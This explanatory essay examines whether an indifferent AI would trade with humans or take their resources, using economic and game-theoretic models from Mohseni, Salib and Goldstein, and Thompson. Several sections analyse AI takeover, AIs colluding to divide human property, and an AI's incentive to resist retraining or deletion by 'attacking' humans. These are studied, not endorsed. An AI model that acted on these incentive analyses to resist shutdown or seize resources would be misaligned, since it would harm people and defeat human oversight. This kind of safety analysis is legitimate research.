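Both sides gain from trade because making a video means giving up a different number of hamburgers for each of them. The AI uses 20 joules to make a video, which is enough for it to make four hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules, which is enough for them to make only one. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, but the person has a comparative advantage in videos. If the AI became a million times more efficient at making both, the range of prices would stay the same, but the AI would save only a hundred-thousandth of a joule per trade.

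Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote Hall as writing that "in a surprisingly strong sense, ethics and science are the same thing". Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues more modestly that an AI of roughly human ability would add so little to AI research by itself that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. The AI would have reason to abandon trade only once it could match the normal pace of hardware improvement on its own.

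That could happen quite soon. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumed that computers would keep improving at their historical rate and estimated that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. The accountant's reasons for trading might not apply to its successor.

The economics writer Noah Smith applies comparative advantage to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one because his own time is worth more spent on deals. In Smith's AI example, an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI conducts it and $200 if a human doctor does. The computing power for the AI's appointment could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and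 the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

Many technologists reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that computing power will always be limited, so somebody has to decide what to use it for. As AI produces more wealth, demand for the most valuable uses of computing power also rises, so using it for anything else still means giving up something valuable.

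Smith concludes only that well-paid work for most people is possible, and he assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. His argument is about an economy with very good tools, so it doesn't show how an agent with its own goals would treat people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down far from the situations it was meant to describe.

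Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, find that some mutually beneficial trades won't happen in their model. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own production, but it recovers money spent on another agent's products only if the other side buys something back. It therefore buys from another agent only if that at least doubles the benefit it gets per dollar. When some agents are far more powerful than others, in some equilibria the weaker agents buy nothing from the stronger ones and so gain nothing from their abilities. These results depend on a fixed supply of money and on agents that care only about the very long run, so they are weak evidence about trade in general.

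### When taking is better than trading

In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by trading for a video. If it took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. It would have to make a thousand trades to save as much energy as it could get by taking the person's supply once. The principle of comparative advantage leaves this option out because it assumes that each side keeps its own resources. An indifferent agent would trade only if:

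gain from trade > value of what it could take − cost of taking it

The AI gains more from trade here only if it would have to use more than 9,990 joules to take the person's energy. As the AI becomes more efficient, trade becomes less attractive relative to taking the energy. If the AI could make both goods with a tenth of the energy, it would save only 1 joule per trade, but it could make 5,000 videos with the person's 10,000 joules.

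Some things are hard to take by force, though. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, responds to the claim that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do much useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and mending things in places people can't reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to sweep it. We couldn't get this work by force, and killing the ants would get us little more than their dirt and a few crumbs.

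Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. If we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain. She adds that ants wouldn't need to share many concepts with us, since "go over there and we won't kill you" is a useful offer. An AI could talk to us, so this communication barrier would not prevent trade.

But communication doesn't ensure that the stronger side will trade. People can communicate with dogs and horses and reward them for work, yet they usually own these animals, breed them for human purposes and decide what they get in return. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved but still forced them to work. An AI could likewise use language to give humans orders as well as to make them offers.

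Trade also requires trust. Suppose that hiring a human worker saves an AI 10 joules, but one worker in a thousand will smash a machine that takes 20,000 joules to replace. The expected damage is 20 joules per worker, so the AI is better off hiring nobody. Slow negotiations could also cancel out a small gain.

The AI could also build a replacement for human workers. If we could make an ant-sized robot that cleaned the cafeteria for $1 a day, we wouldn't hire the ants for $5, even if they spoke perfect English. Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She points out that this may happen well after they become powerful, and that people might have niche uses in the meantime. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. An indifferent agent would give something in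 return for that, but never more than the effort and resources needed to remove the creature by other means.

### When a wage does not cover the cost of living

Even if no one uses force, people could also lose what they need to live. Suppose the person in the hamburger example has no energy and has to buy it. With 10,000 joules he can make one video, so he can offer at most one video for them. The AI can make 500 videos with the same energy and will outbid him. He still has a comparative advantage in making videos, but he can't get the energy to make them.

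Something like this happened to horses. Smith explains that their comparative advantage was pulling things, and that their food became cheaper over time. But they also needed city land for stables and people's time for their care. Once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time had more profitable uses, and Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

Smith thinks energy is the scarce resource that people and AI would compete for. He writes that if energy were the only limit on computing power, it could make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI. He doubts that it will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so other bottlenecks must be holding back the supply of computing power. Those bottlenecks don't involve resources that people need to live.

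People also differ from horses because they can own property and have a say in government. If the person in the example owned the 10,000 joules and several AIs were bidding for them, he could sell them for nearly 500 videos and stop working. People who own land and power stations could become very rich this way if the AIs respected their ownership. Smith also expects most governments to limit AI's energy use, or tax the AI's owners, before people starve. When he republished the essay two years later, he said it could be read as a call for laws that limit data centres. But governments don't always step in. Smith mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and that cash crops are thought to have made worse.

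Economists who have modelled full automation expect wages to depend heavily on whether any work remains that only people can do. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first raise wages by making human workers more productive. Once computers do most jobs, they can replace workers more than they help them, and wages can fall.

Mohseni cites the economist Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh, for the result that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing needed to replace human work. If a computer could do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, nobody would have a financial reason to pay that person more. They would earn $4 for an eight-hour day, even if their living costs were higher.

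Smith reads Korinek and Suh more hopefully. He says wages in their model collapse suddenly when machines take over the last task, but never to zero, because comparative advantage still gives human work some value. If a few tasks remain that only people can do, wages can grow without limit. He adds that scarce land and energy could push wages down in the long term, while new inventions could push them up.

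A wage above zero may still be too low to buy enough food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage implies some human labour will stay valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. People could live on income from property instead of wages, but that would depend on who owned the property and whether anything protected their claim to it.

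### How much the AI must depend on people

Mohseni's model combines these problems. It has one unit of resources, which people and an AI divide between them. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The model uses three other quantities:

- **The AI's independence (θ).** This is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
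- **The share people need (x_h).** This is the share of resources that would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- **The upkeep share (x̄).** This is the smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going, so that they can help the AI.

Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If it produces κ units of whatever it wants from all the resources at full productivity, it can get κθ on its own. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it gets κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the arrangement only if x is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x is more than x_h. An exchange that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible exactly when:

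θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The share people need depends on how productive AI makes the resources they keep. Mohseni writes their payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes the resources people keep ten times as productive, they reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources. If the upkeep share is also no more than a tenth, exchange can work only while the AI's independence is below 0.9.

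For example, an AI with an independence of 0.7 would give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep human help, so any share between 10% and 30% would benefit both sides. At 0.95, it would give up at most 5%, half of the 10% that people need. The condition depends on how much of the AI's output relies on people. The AI's capability, κ, drops out because it multiplies what the AI gets with and without human help by the same amount.

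Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people might still get a bad one. In bargaining theory, a side's disagreement point is what it ends up with if negotiations fail. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection may be better off than if he refused, but worse off than if the gang had never come. Similarly, people might accept a deal that left them worse off than before AI if they expected to lose even more without one. Mohseni uses "cost of conflict" to mean the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people would lose without a deal, whether or not there was a war.

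Suppose the AI can dictate terms, the upkeep share is 5%, and people would lose half of their earlier payoff if negotiations failed. The AI would offer 5% of the resources, which gives people a payoff of 0.39. That is less than the 0.63 they had before AI, but they would accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32. This holds even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's quantities. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

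If people could damage the AI's output when negotiations failed, it might offer them more. Suppose its independence is 0.95 and people could destroy 8% of its maximum output. It would then give up to 13% of the resources (5% for their help and 8% to avoid the damage), which is more than the 10% they need. But at any share above 5%, the AI would do better if people weren't there, so Mohseni doesn't count this as a relationship that benefits both sides.

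### When the AI no longer needs people

At an independence of 1, people add nothing to the AI's output. If they can't do it any damage either, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to leave them anything it can use. Mohseni asks how much the AI would then have to care. He gives human welfare a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the AI's own goal the remaining weight, 1 − α. Leaving people the share they need reduces the AI's goal output by κx_h and gives people their earlier payoff, b_H, which is 0.63. The AI has to value what people get at least as much as what it gives up:

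α × b_H ≥ (1 − α) × κx_h

Rearranging this gives the lowest weight that could be enough, κx_h / (κx_h + b_H). The AI may need to care more if it has all the bargaining power. With x_h at 0.1, the results are:

| AI's capability (κ) | Lowest weight that could be enough | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
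| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Mohseni cautions that a particular value of α is meaningful only relative to the units in which we measure the two payoffs. If we counted the AI's output in thousands, its capability would be 1 instead of 1,000, and the lowest weight in the last row of the table would be 0.14 instead of 0.994, even though the AI itself would be the same. The 0.994 therefore doesn't mean that a highly capable AI needs to share 99% of human values.

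The trend doesn't depend on the units, as long as we keep them fixed. To spare people, the AI has to care about a unit of human welfare at least 0.16κ times as much as a unit of its own goal. This minimum grows tenfold when the AI's capability does. An AI that cared enough to spare people when it could do little with their resources might not care enough when it could do much more with them.

The AI also has to care about what actually makes people well off. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to a measure of human welfare, but half of that measure tracks how people are doing and the other half never changes. In Mohseni's model, the AI would bargain as if it gave people's actual welfare a weight of 0.82.

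### Would AI's independence keep growing?

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. This dependence would end only if AI did all the work people do and robots built and maintained everything that goes into making computers. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence might not end.

If computing power is always limited, as Smith argues, people can always add something, so the AI's independence in the model stays below 1. But they have to add more than they need. At a tenfold gain in human productivity, they would have to account for more than 10% of the AI's output. At a thousandfold gain, 0.1% would be enough, provided the upkeep share fell as far. Trade could therefore survive even if people became almost useless to the AI, as long as their needs shrank faster than their usefulness. Mohseni argues that technology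 can reduce how much land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Nobody has measured either trend well enough to predict whether needs or usefulness would shrink faster.

Biology has examples of very unequal partnerships that last. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from once-independent bacteria and have stayed inside their hosts even though most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. But when a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job, it lost its mitochondrion. Mohseni uses the case to argue that such partnerships last while the stronger side needs the weaker one, or controls its reproduction, as people do with livestock.

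### How much more would the AI want?

The rising weights in the table depend on a separate assumption, that the AI's goals are insatiable. As the AI's capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI has to keep rising relative to its value to people. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the share people needed would shrink in step, and the lowest weight that could be enough would stay at its starting value, which is 0.14 in the first row of the table.

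Mohseni reran all his combinations of values with an AI whose goal didn't become more valuable as its capability grew. With the growing goal, 42% of the combinations required a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999, while none required 0.9 or more with the other goal. But the two sides reached a mutually beneficial exchange in the same 37% of cases. An AI with limited aims would therefore need to care about people much less, but limiting its aims wouldn't help people sell it things it didn't need.

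### Many AIs and many people

Most of the model treats all AIs as one bargaining party and all humans as another. Competition among AIs would help people, because the AIs would bid against one another for human help. In Mohseni's calculation, the bids would rise until people got the full value of what they added, 1 − θ. They would get 30% of the resources at an independence of 0.7 and nothing at an independence of 1, however many AIs were bidding.

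Competition among people would reduce what they gain from trading with an AI. If the AI could buy the same help from any of several groups, they would undercut one another until the winner was no better off than without a deal. This would happen even if the AI couldn't work without human help, because it wouldn't need any particular group. Treating humanity as one party therefore overstates the prospects for trade if people can't act together.

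People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere would do better. Mohseni works through a case in which 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For the same result, the other 95% need the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both, it would need no concern from the AI at an independence of 0.5.

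AIs that care about people might also lose out to others that don't. Suppose AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and those that care leave 10% of theirs to people. An AI that leaves nothing will grow faster unless it expects to lose at least 10% of its resources to penalties. If monitors catch half of these AIs, the penalty has to be at least 20% of an AI's resources to cancel that advantage.

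*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of profit-seeking firms that use AI to help produce more AI. Some machines steer production towards making more machines and away from what people consume. If firms can't see perfectly how their AI systems work, these machines undermine every efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome under competition reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. In this model, ordinary buying and selling is enough to cause the harm, without any single AI becoming strong enough to defeat everyone else.

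## Could law, threats or rival AIs keep the peace?

The usual case for trade rests on the assumption that nobody steals. Courts and police deter most people from stealing, and they might also deter an AI that was strong but could still lose a fight. Suppose such an AI would get 40 units of what it wants by cooperating, 100 from a successful revolt and nothing from a failed one. It does better to cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 40%. That threshold falls as cooperation becomes less rewarding. If cooperating brings the AI only 5 units, a 6% chance of winning is enough to make revolt worthwhile. If it expects its owners to delete it even if it cooperates, any chance of winning is enough.

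### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say they think today's law puts capable AI systems in roughly that last position. They point out that an AI is its developer's property, so the developer may retrain, replace or delete it at will. The developer will often want to, because an AI whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. An AI that planned ahead would expect this and have reason to resist. If it did, the police, and perhaps the army, would side with the developer, so the AI would have to contend with far more people than just its developer.

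They model the situation as a game between two players, humans and an AI, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, since a half-defeated opponent might strike back. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first:

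| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

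Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order assumes that the winner takes everything that survives, that fighting destroys a lot, and that attacking is better than being attacked. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by starting a fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game is already realistic in one respect, since companies routinely retire old models. An AI that expected humans to "attack" in this broad sense would usually be right.

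### What legal rights would change

Threatening an AI with punishment would add little if it already expected its owners to delete it. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the law makes owners treat an obedient AI well enough that its payoff rises from 0 to 1,500, while the humans' payoff from exploiting it falls from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if exploiting an obedient AI had been worth only 3,999 to humans before the law, no such arrangement would work, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave them with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, because humans would lose whatever it gained.

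Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. The right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

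In the model, each exchange under an enforceable contract gives both sides 3 units. Attacking a peaceful opponent gains the attacker 5,000 units but ends the game, while trading partners can trade again. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation values a distant exchange the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but it could mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 units. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount per exchange is below 0.06%. That is easy to meet if humans and AIs make thousands of exchanges a day, and harder if they make a few large ones a year.

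Fear is a bigger problem. Even if a lifetime of trade is worth more than any attack, each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose humans will either attack at the outset or never. How much suspicion the peace can survive then depends on how much trade is worth to the AI:

| Value of long-run trade to the AI | The AI attacks if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above |
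|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

At 1,667 exchanges, almost any suspicion would start a war, and the gains from trade would have to be much larger for peace to be robust. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their game has both a peaceful outcome and a violent one, and they suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up value they could easily have kept, which would be some evidence that they meant to keep their word. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines and bans could deter them.

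Some evidence that trade promotes peace comes from research on human groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These studies suggest that trade can help people who distrust one another, but neither group in them was about to stop needing the other, as powerful AI agents might stop needing humans.

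### The AIs that the proposal leaves out

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human level. They leave out AIs that humans can reliably control, such as GPT-4, because the rights would make little difference to the danger. They also leave out AIs that could reliably overpower humanity and would gain nothing from trading with it. If the first candidates for rights are of that kind, Salib and Goldstein write, humanity will die whether or not it grants them rights.

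Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument is about one of these very powerful AIs, so the proposal doesn't refute it. The proposal concerns an earlier period, when an AI would still have to worry about losing. It could make the later period more dangerous if an AI used its earnings to buy computers and weapons until it no longer needed peace.

Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, withholding rights leads to immediate war, so granting them can at worst delay it. They admit that a delayed war could be worse, since humans might have won the earlier one. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. It would also deny them the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely.

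The reply holds only if the payoffs in the first table are right. If an AI without rights would probably not have attacked, because its chances were poor or its aims were modest, giving it property could create a new danger. The duties also work only if regulators notice when an AI breaks them, which would be hardest with the AIs that had the most to hide.

### Why bargaining might fail

Most conflicts of interest between countries never become wars. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains this with a bargaining model from political science. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally a way to divide them that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from war, so both do better with any peaceful division that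 gives each more than 40%.

Such a settlement needn't be fair. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from war and humans could expect 8%. A settlement would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. The closer the AIs came to certain victory without losses, the less humans could hold out for, and at some point their share would be too small to feed everyone.

Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would be more likely than two countries to miss a settlement that both preferred. One reason is that they would have poor information about each other's strength. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each might expect war to bring it 60% of what is at stake after losses from the fighting, and no division can give both sides that much. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to see how they reach their decisions. The weapons would also be new, and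 the two sides might interpret the same evidence differently. An AI could try to correct people's estimates by demonstrating its strength, but showing them how it could attack might also help them block the attack.

The other main reason is that one side may be unable to make its promises believable. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it often comes from a shift in power. Suppose that humans and AIs are evenly matched now, but next year the AIs will have a 90% chance of winning a war. The AIs offer a permanent equal split. But next year they could expect 72% from a war, so they would have no reason to keep accepting 50%, and humans would end up with at most 28%. Humans can expect 40% by fighting now, so they attack, although both sides would have preferred an equal split that lasted.

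Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War this way, blaming it on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse with AIs because their abilities may grow in sudden jumps or they may improve themselves. He suggests capping increases in their abilities. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. Trade does give humans more reason to wait, but it doesn't stop an AI that has become stronger from demanding new terms.

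Once a war has started, enemies sometimes limit it without a formal agreement. They may spare each other's cities or treat prisoners well because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would lack the similarities this depends on, since AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. He suggests, among other things, giving AIs their own territory and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

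He also excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing in a war.

### Ruling instead of destroying

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, tries to extend the economic argument to an AI that nobody can defeat. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips, then takes away humanity's protections over four cases.

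In the mildest case, a government can still punish the AI. The AI buys the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it, but that depends on whether humans would find punishment worthwhile. If they lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, they will punish it. If they lose only 5 from the theft, they do better to let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AIs, much as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, unless the government punished small thefts as a warning.

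Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control their own area. If the local AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI may therefore prefer to take only a part and keep its producers.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has a stake in what his subjects produce. If the AI takes everything today, people will have less reason to mine zinc tomorrow, so it may prefer to tax them.

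Skimming and taxing involve the same calculation. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taking only a part. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit in the next period compared with a unit now. Restraint is at least as good as taking everything when:

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

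Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra zinc the AI gets now by taking everything. The left side is what it loses in the next period as a result, after discounting. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the discount factor has to be at least two-thirds. The totals for several discount factors are:

| Discount factor | Total from taking a part each period | Total from taking everything at once |
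|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future. If such an AI were powerful enough, it would take everything at once, as in the first row of the table. But his warning applies to an AI that already has this power, and a short-sighted AI would have less reason to spend years acquiring it.

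In the bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, so it has no stake in their future. Thompson adapts a solution from a study of bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and people then produce what they owe. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on arrival one period later, but the AI could get 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays if its discount factor is at least 30/50, or 0.6. Otherwise it ignores them, and they live at subsistence level.

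Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

Even where Thompson's argument works, people might live very badly. He says it also covers slavery, since a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that increased their output. People in that world would survive, but only on the AI's terms, so his result is more an argument against expecting extinction than against Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

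### What people can produce or destroy

All these arrangements require people to produce something the AI can't easily replace, or to pose a threat it can't easily ignore. A settlement is better for the AI than war only if it would lose something by fighting. A ruler has a stake in its subjects only if they produce more for it than it could produce without them.

Thompson's condition depends on his assumption that, after taking everything, the AI would get less in later periods than it would have got from taxes. Suppose instead that its robots could run the captured mines and produce 45 units of zinc per period. Then s is 45, which is more than the 40 it would get from taxes. The condition now requires a discount factor of at least 60/55, but the factor can't be above 1, so the AI does better to take everything, however patient it is.

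Payment in advance has a similar limit. An AI can't steal zinc that people haven't mined, but it can take the ore, along with the land and sunlight people use for farming. People who refuse to work withhold only their labour.

Thompson thinks an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs would have little reason to steal, but might harm people through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. But people would probably have nothing to offer an AI that could get everything it wanted without them.

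Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong before it could ignore what it would lose in a war. It would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to destroy those resources in desperation. They suggest that people could increase an AI's losses with a "dead hand", an automatic system that would cripple production of the most advanced chips if an AI attacked. Most ordinary computing uses other hardware, so people would lose less than the AI would.

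Such a system could give people some of the leverage that Mohseni's model requires, where the damage they can do must outweigh the share of resources they need. But the AI would have reason to disable the system, stockpile chips or build factories elsewhere before attacking, and a false alarm could destroy the chip plants in peacetime. The threat would be most useful while the AI still depended on a few plants that humans controlled. The AI would also have the most to gain from trade during that period, so the various protections would probably weaken at about the same time.

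### Would rival AIs protect people?

People might be safer among several powerful AIs than under one, since each could hold the others back, but there might not be several. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI of human-level ability might act as a single decision-maker even with millions of copies, if the copies shared its goals and could coordinate. They add that its arrival might discourage investment in other AIs.

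Different AIs could also learn to act together. Goldstein describes how they might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research, and later set up police forces to protect themselves from hostile humans and rogue AIs. Eventually, they could tax one another and become powerful enough to rival human states.

Thompson's case for competition assumes that the AIs don't collude. If they do, he says, people are back under a single ruler. His model also assumes that the rival takes less than the local AI would after a seizure, and that people can bring their productive capacity with them. That last assumption can hold for engineers, but not for people whose production depends on farmland or mines.

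The bargaining model suggests why rival AIs might prefer dividing humans' resources to fighting each other. Suppose two equally strong AIs each control 45% of all resources and humans hold the other 10%. If the AIs fought over everything and destroyed 20% of it, each could expect to end up with 40%. If they split the humans' share instead, each would have 50%, minus whatever was lost in seizing it. People could try to hire one of the AIs to protect them, but they would have to offer it more than the 5% it would gain by joining the seizure, which is over half of what they had. Even then, that AI might still not want to risk a war with its rival.

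Russia, Prussia and Austria did something similar to Poland between 1772 and 1795. They distrusted one another, and they kept the balance between them by dividing the country until nothing was left. Rivalry protects a weak neighbour better when no power will let another take it and they can't agree how to divide it. The commitment problems Goldstein describes could stop AIs from agreeing, since each might fear that another would use its new resources to attack. But the same problems would also make war between the AIs more likely, and people might not survive it.

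A more hopeful argument is that AIs would need property law to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would weaken it. Salib and Goldstein cite a relevant case from Portugal, although they use it to show why trading partners need legal protection. The Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry, which damaged trade for other Portuguese merchants too. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese trader, because they could lose their money if the Inquisition imprisoned someone who owed it to them.

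The Inquisition carried on anyway. Foreign merchants also had particular reason to worry, because they couldn't be sure who would be arrested next. If AIs drew a clear line between themselves and humans, they could take human property without necessarily making any AI feel less secure. Slaveholding societies, for example, still enforced contracts between free people. The line would reassure the strongest AIs most. Weaker AIs might fear that the strong would take their property next, so they would have the most reason to defend human property, though they would be least able to do it.

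## Would greater intelligence make an agent ethical?

Courts and threats restrain an agent only while it has something to lose. An agent that understood ethics might treat people well even when nobody could punish it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more capable machine would also be more moral.

The evidence from humans is mixed. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* lists scientists from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and its examples of real evil include Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist and committed Nazi. Neither observation is based on a proper sample. Even a strong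 link between intelligence and decency in people would tell us little about machines, because most scientists have ordinary human sympathies and grew up among other people.

### Does cooperation make ethics pay?

Waser's claim that ethics attracts intelligent behaviour relies on instrumental convergence. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise it, cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical. The argument has roughly three steps:

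1. Help from others makes almost any goal easier to achieve.
2. Others keep helping only those who treat them well.
3. An intelligent agent will see this and treat others well.

Game theory supports this up to a point. Suppose two neighbours can each help with the other's harvest or refuse. If both help, each gets 3 a season, and if both refuse, each gets 1. A neighbour who accepts help and gives none gets 5, while the other gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in a single season each does better to refuse. But suppose there is always another season, and each will stop helping for good if the other ever refuses. Cheating then brings 5 once and 1 in every later season. With δ again as the discount factor, helping is at least as good as cheating when:

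3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.5. Neighbours who care enough about the future can therefore cooperate without police or a conscience. They do so because each can hurt the other by withdrawing help. If one of them buys machinery and can manage better alone, that threat weakens:

| What the cheat gets each season after losing the other's help | Lowest δ at which helping pays |
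|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None |

In the last row, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. The second step of Waser's argument therefore works only if the agent's partners can withhold something it needs or retaliate in some other way. Armstrong expects most agents to benefit from being able to cooperate with others "of similar ability", but he adds that an AI would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

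Cooperation may not be ethical even when it benefits both sides. If one neighbour helped every season and the other only every second season, the first would get an average payoff of 1.5 and the second 4. The first would still be better off than if neither helped, so the arrangement could last if both were patient enough. Game theorists have shown that repeated games can sustain a wide range of such outcomes, many of them unfair.

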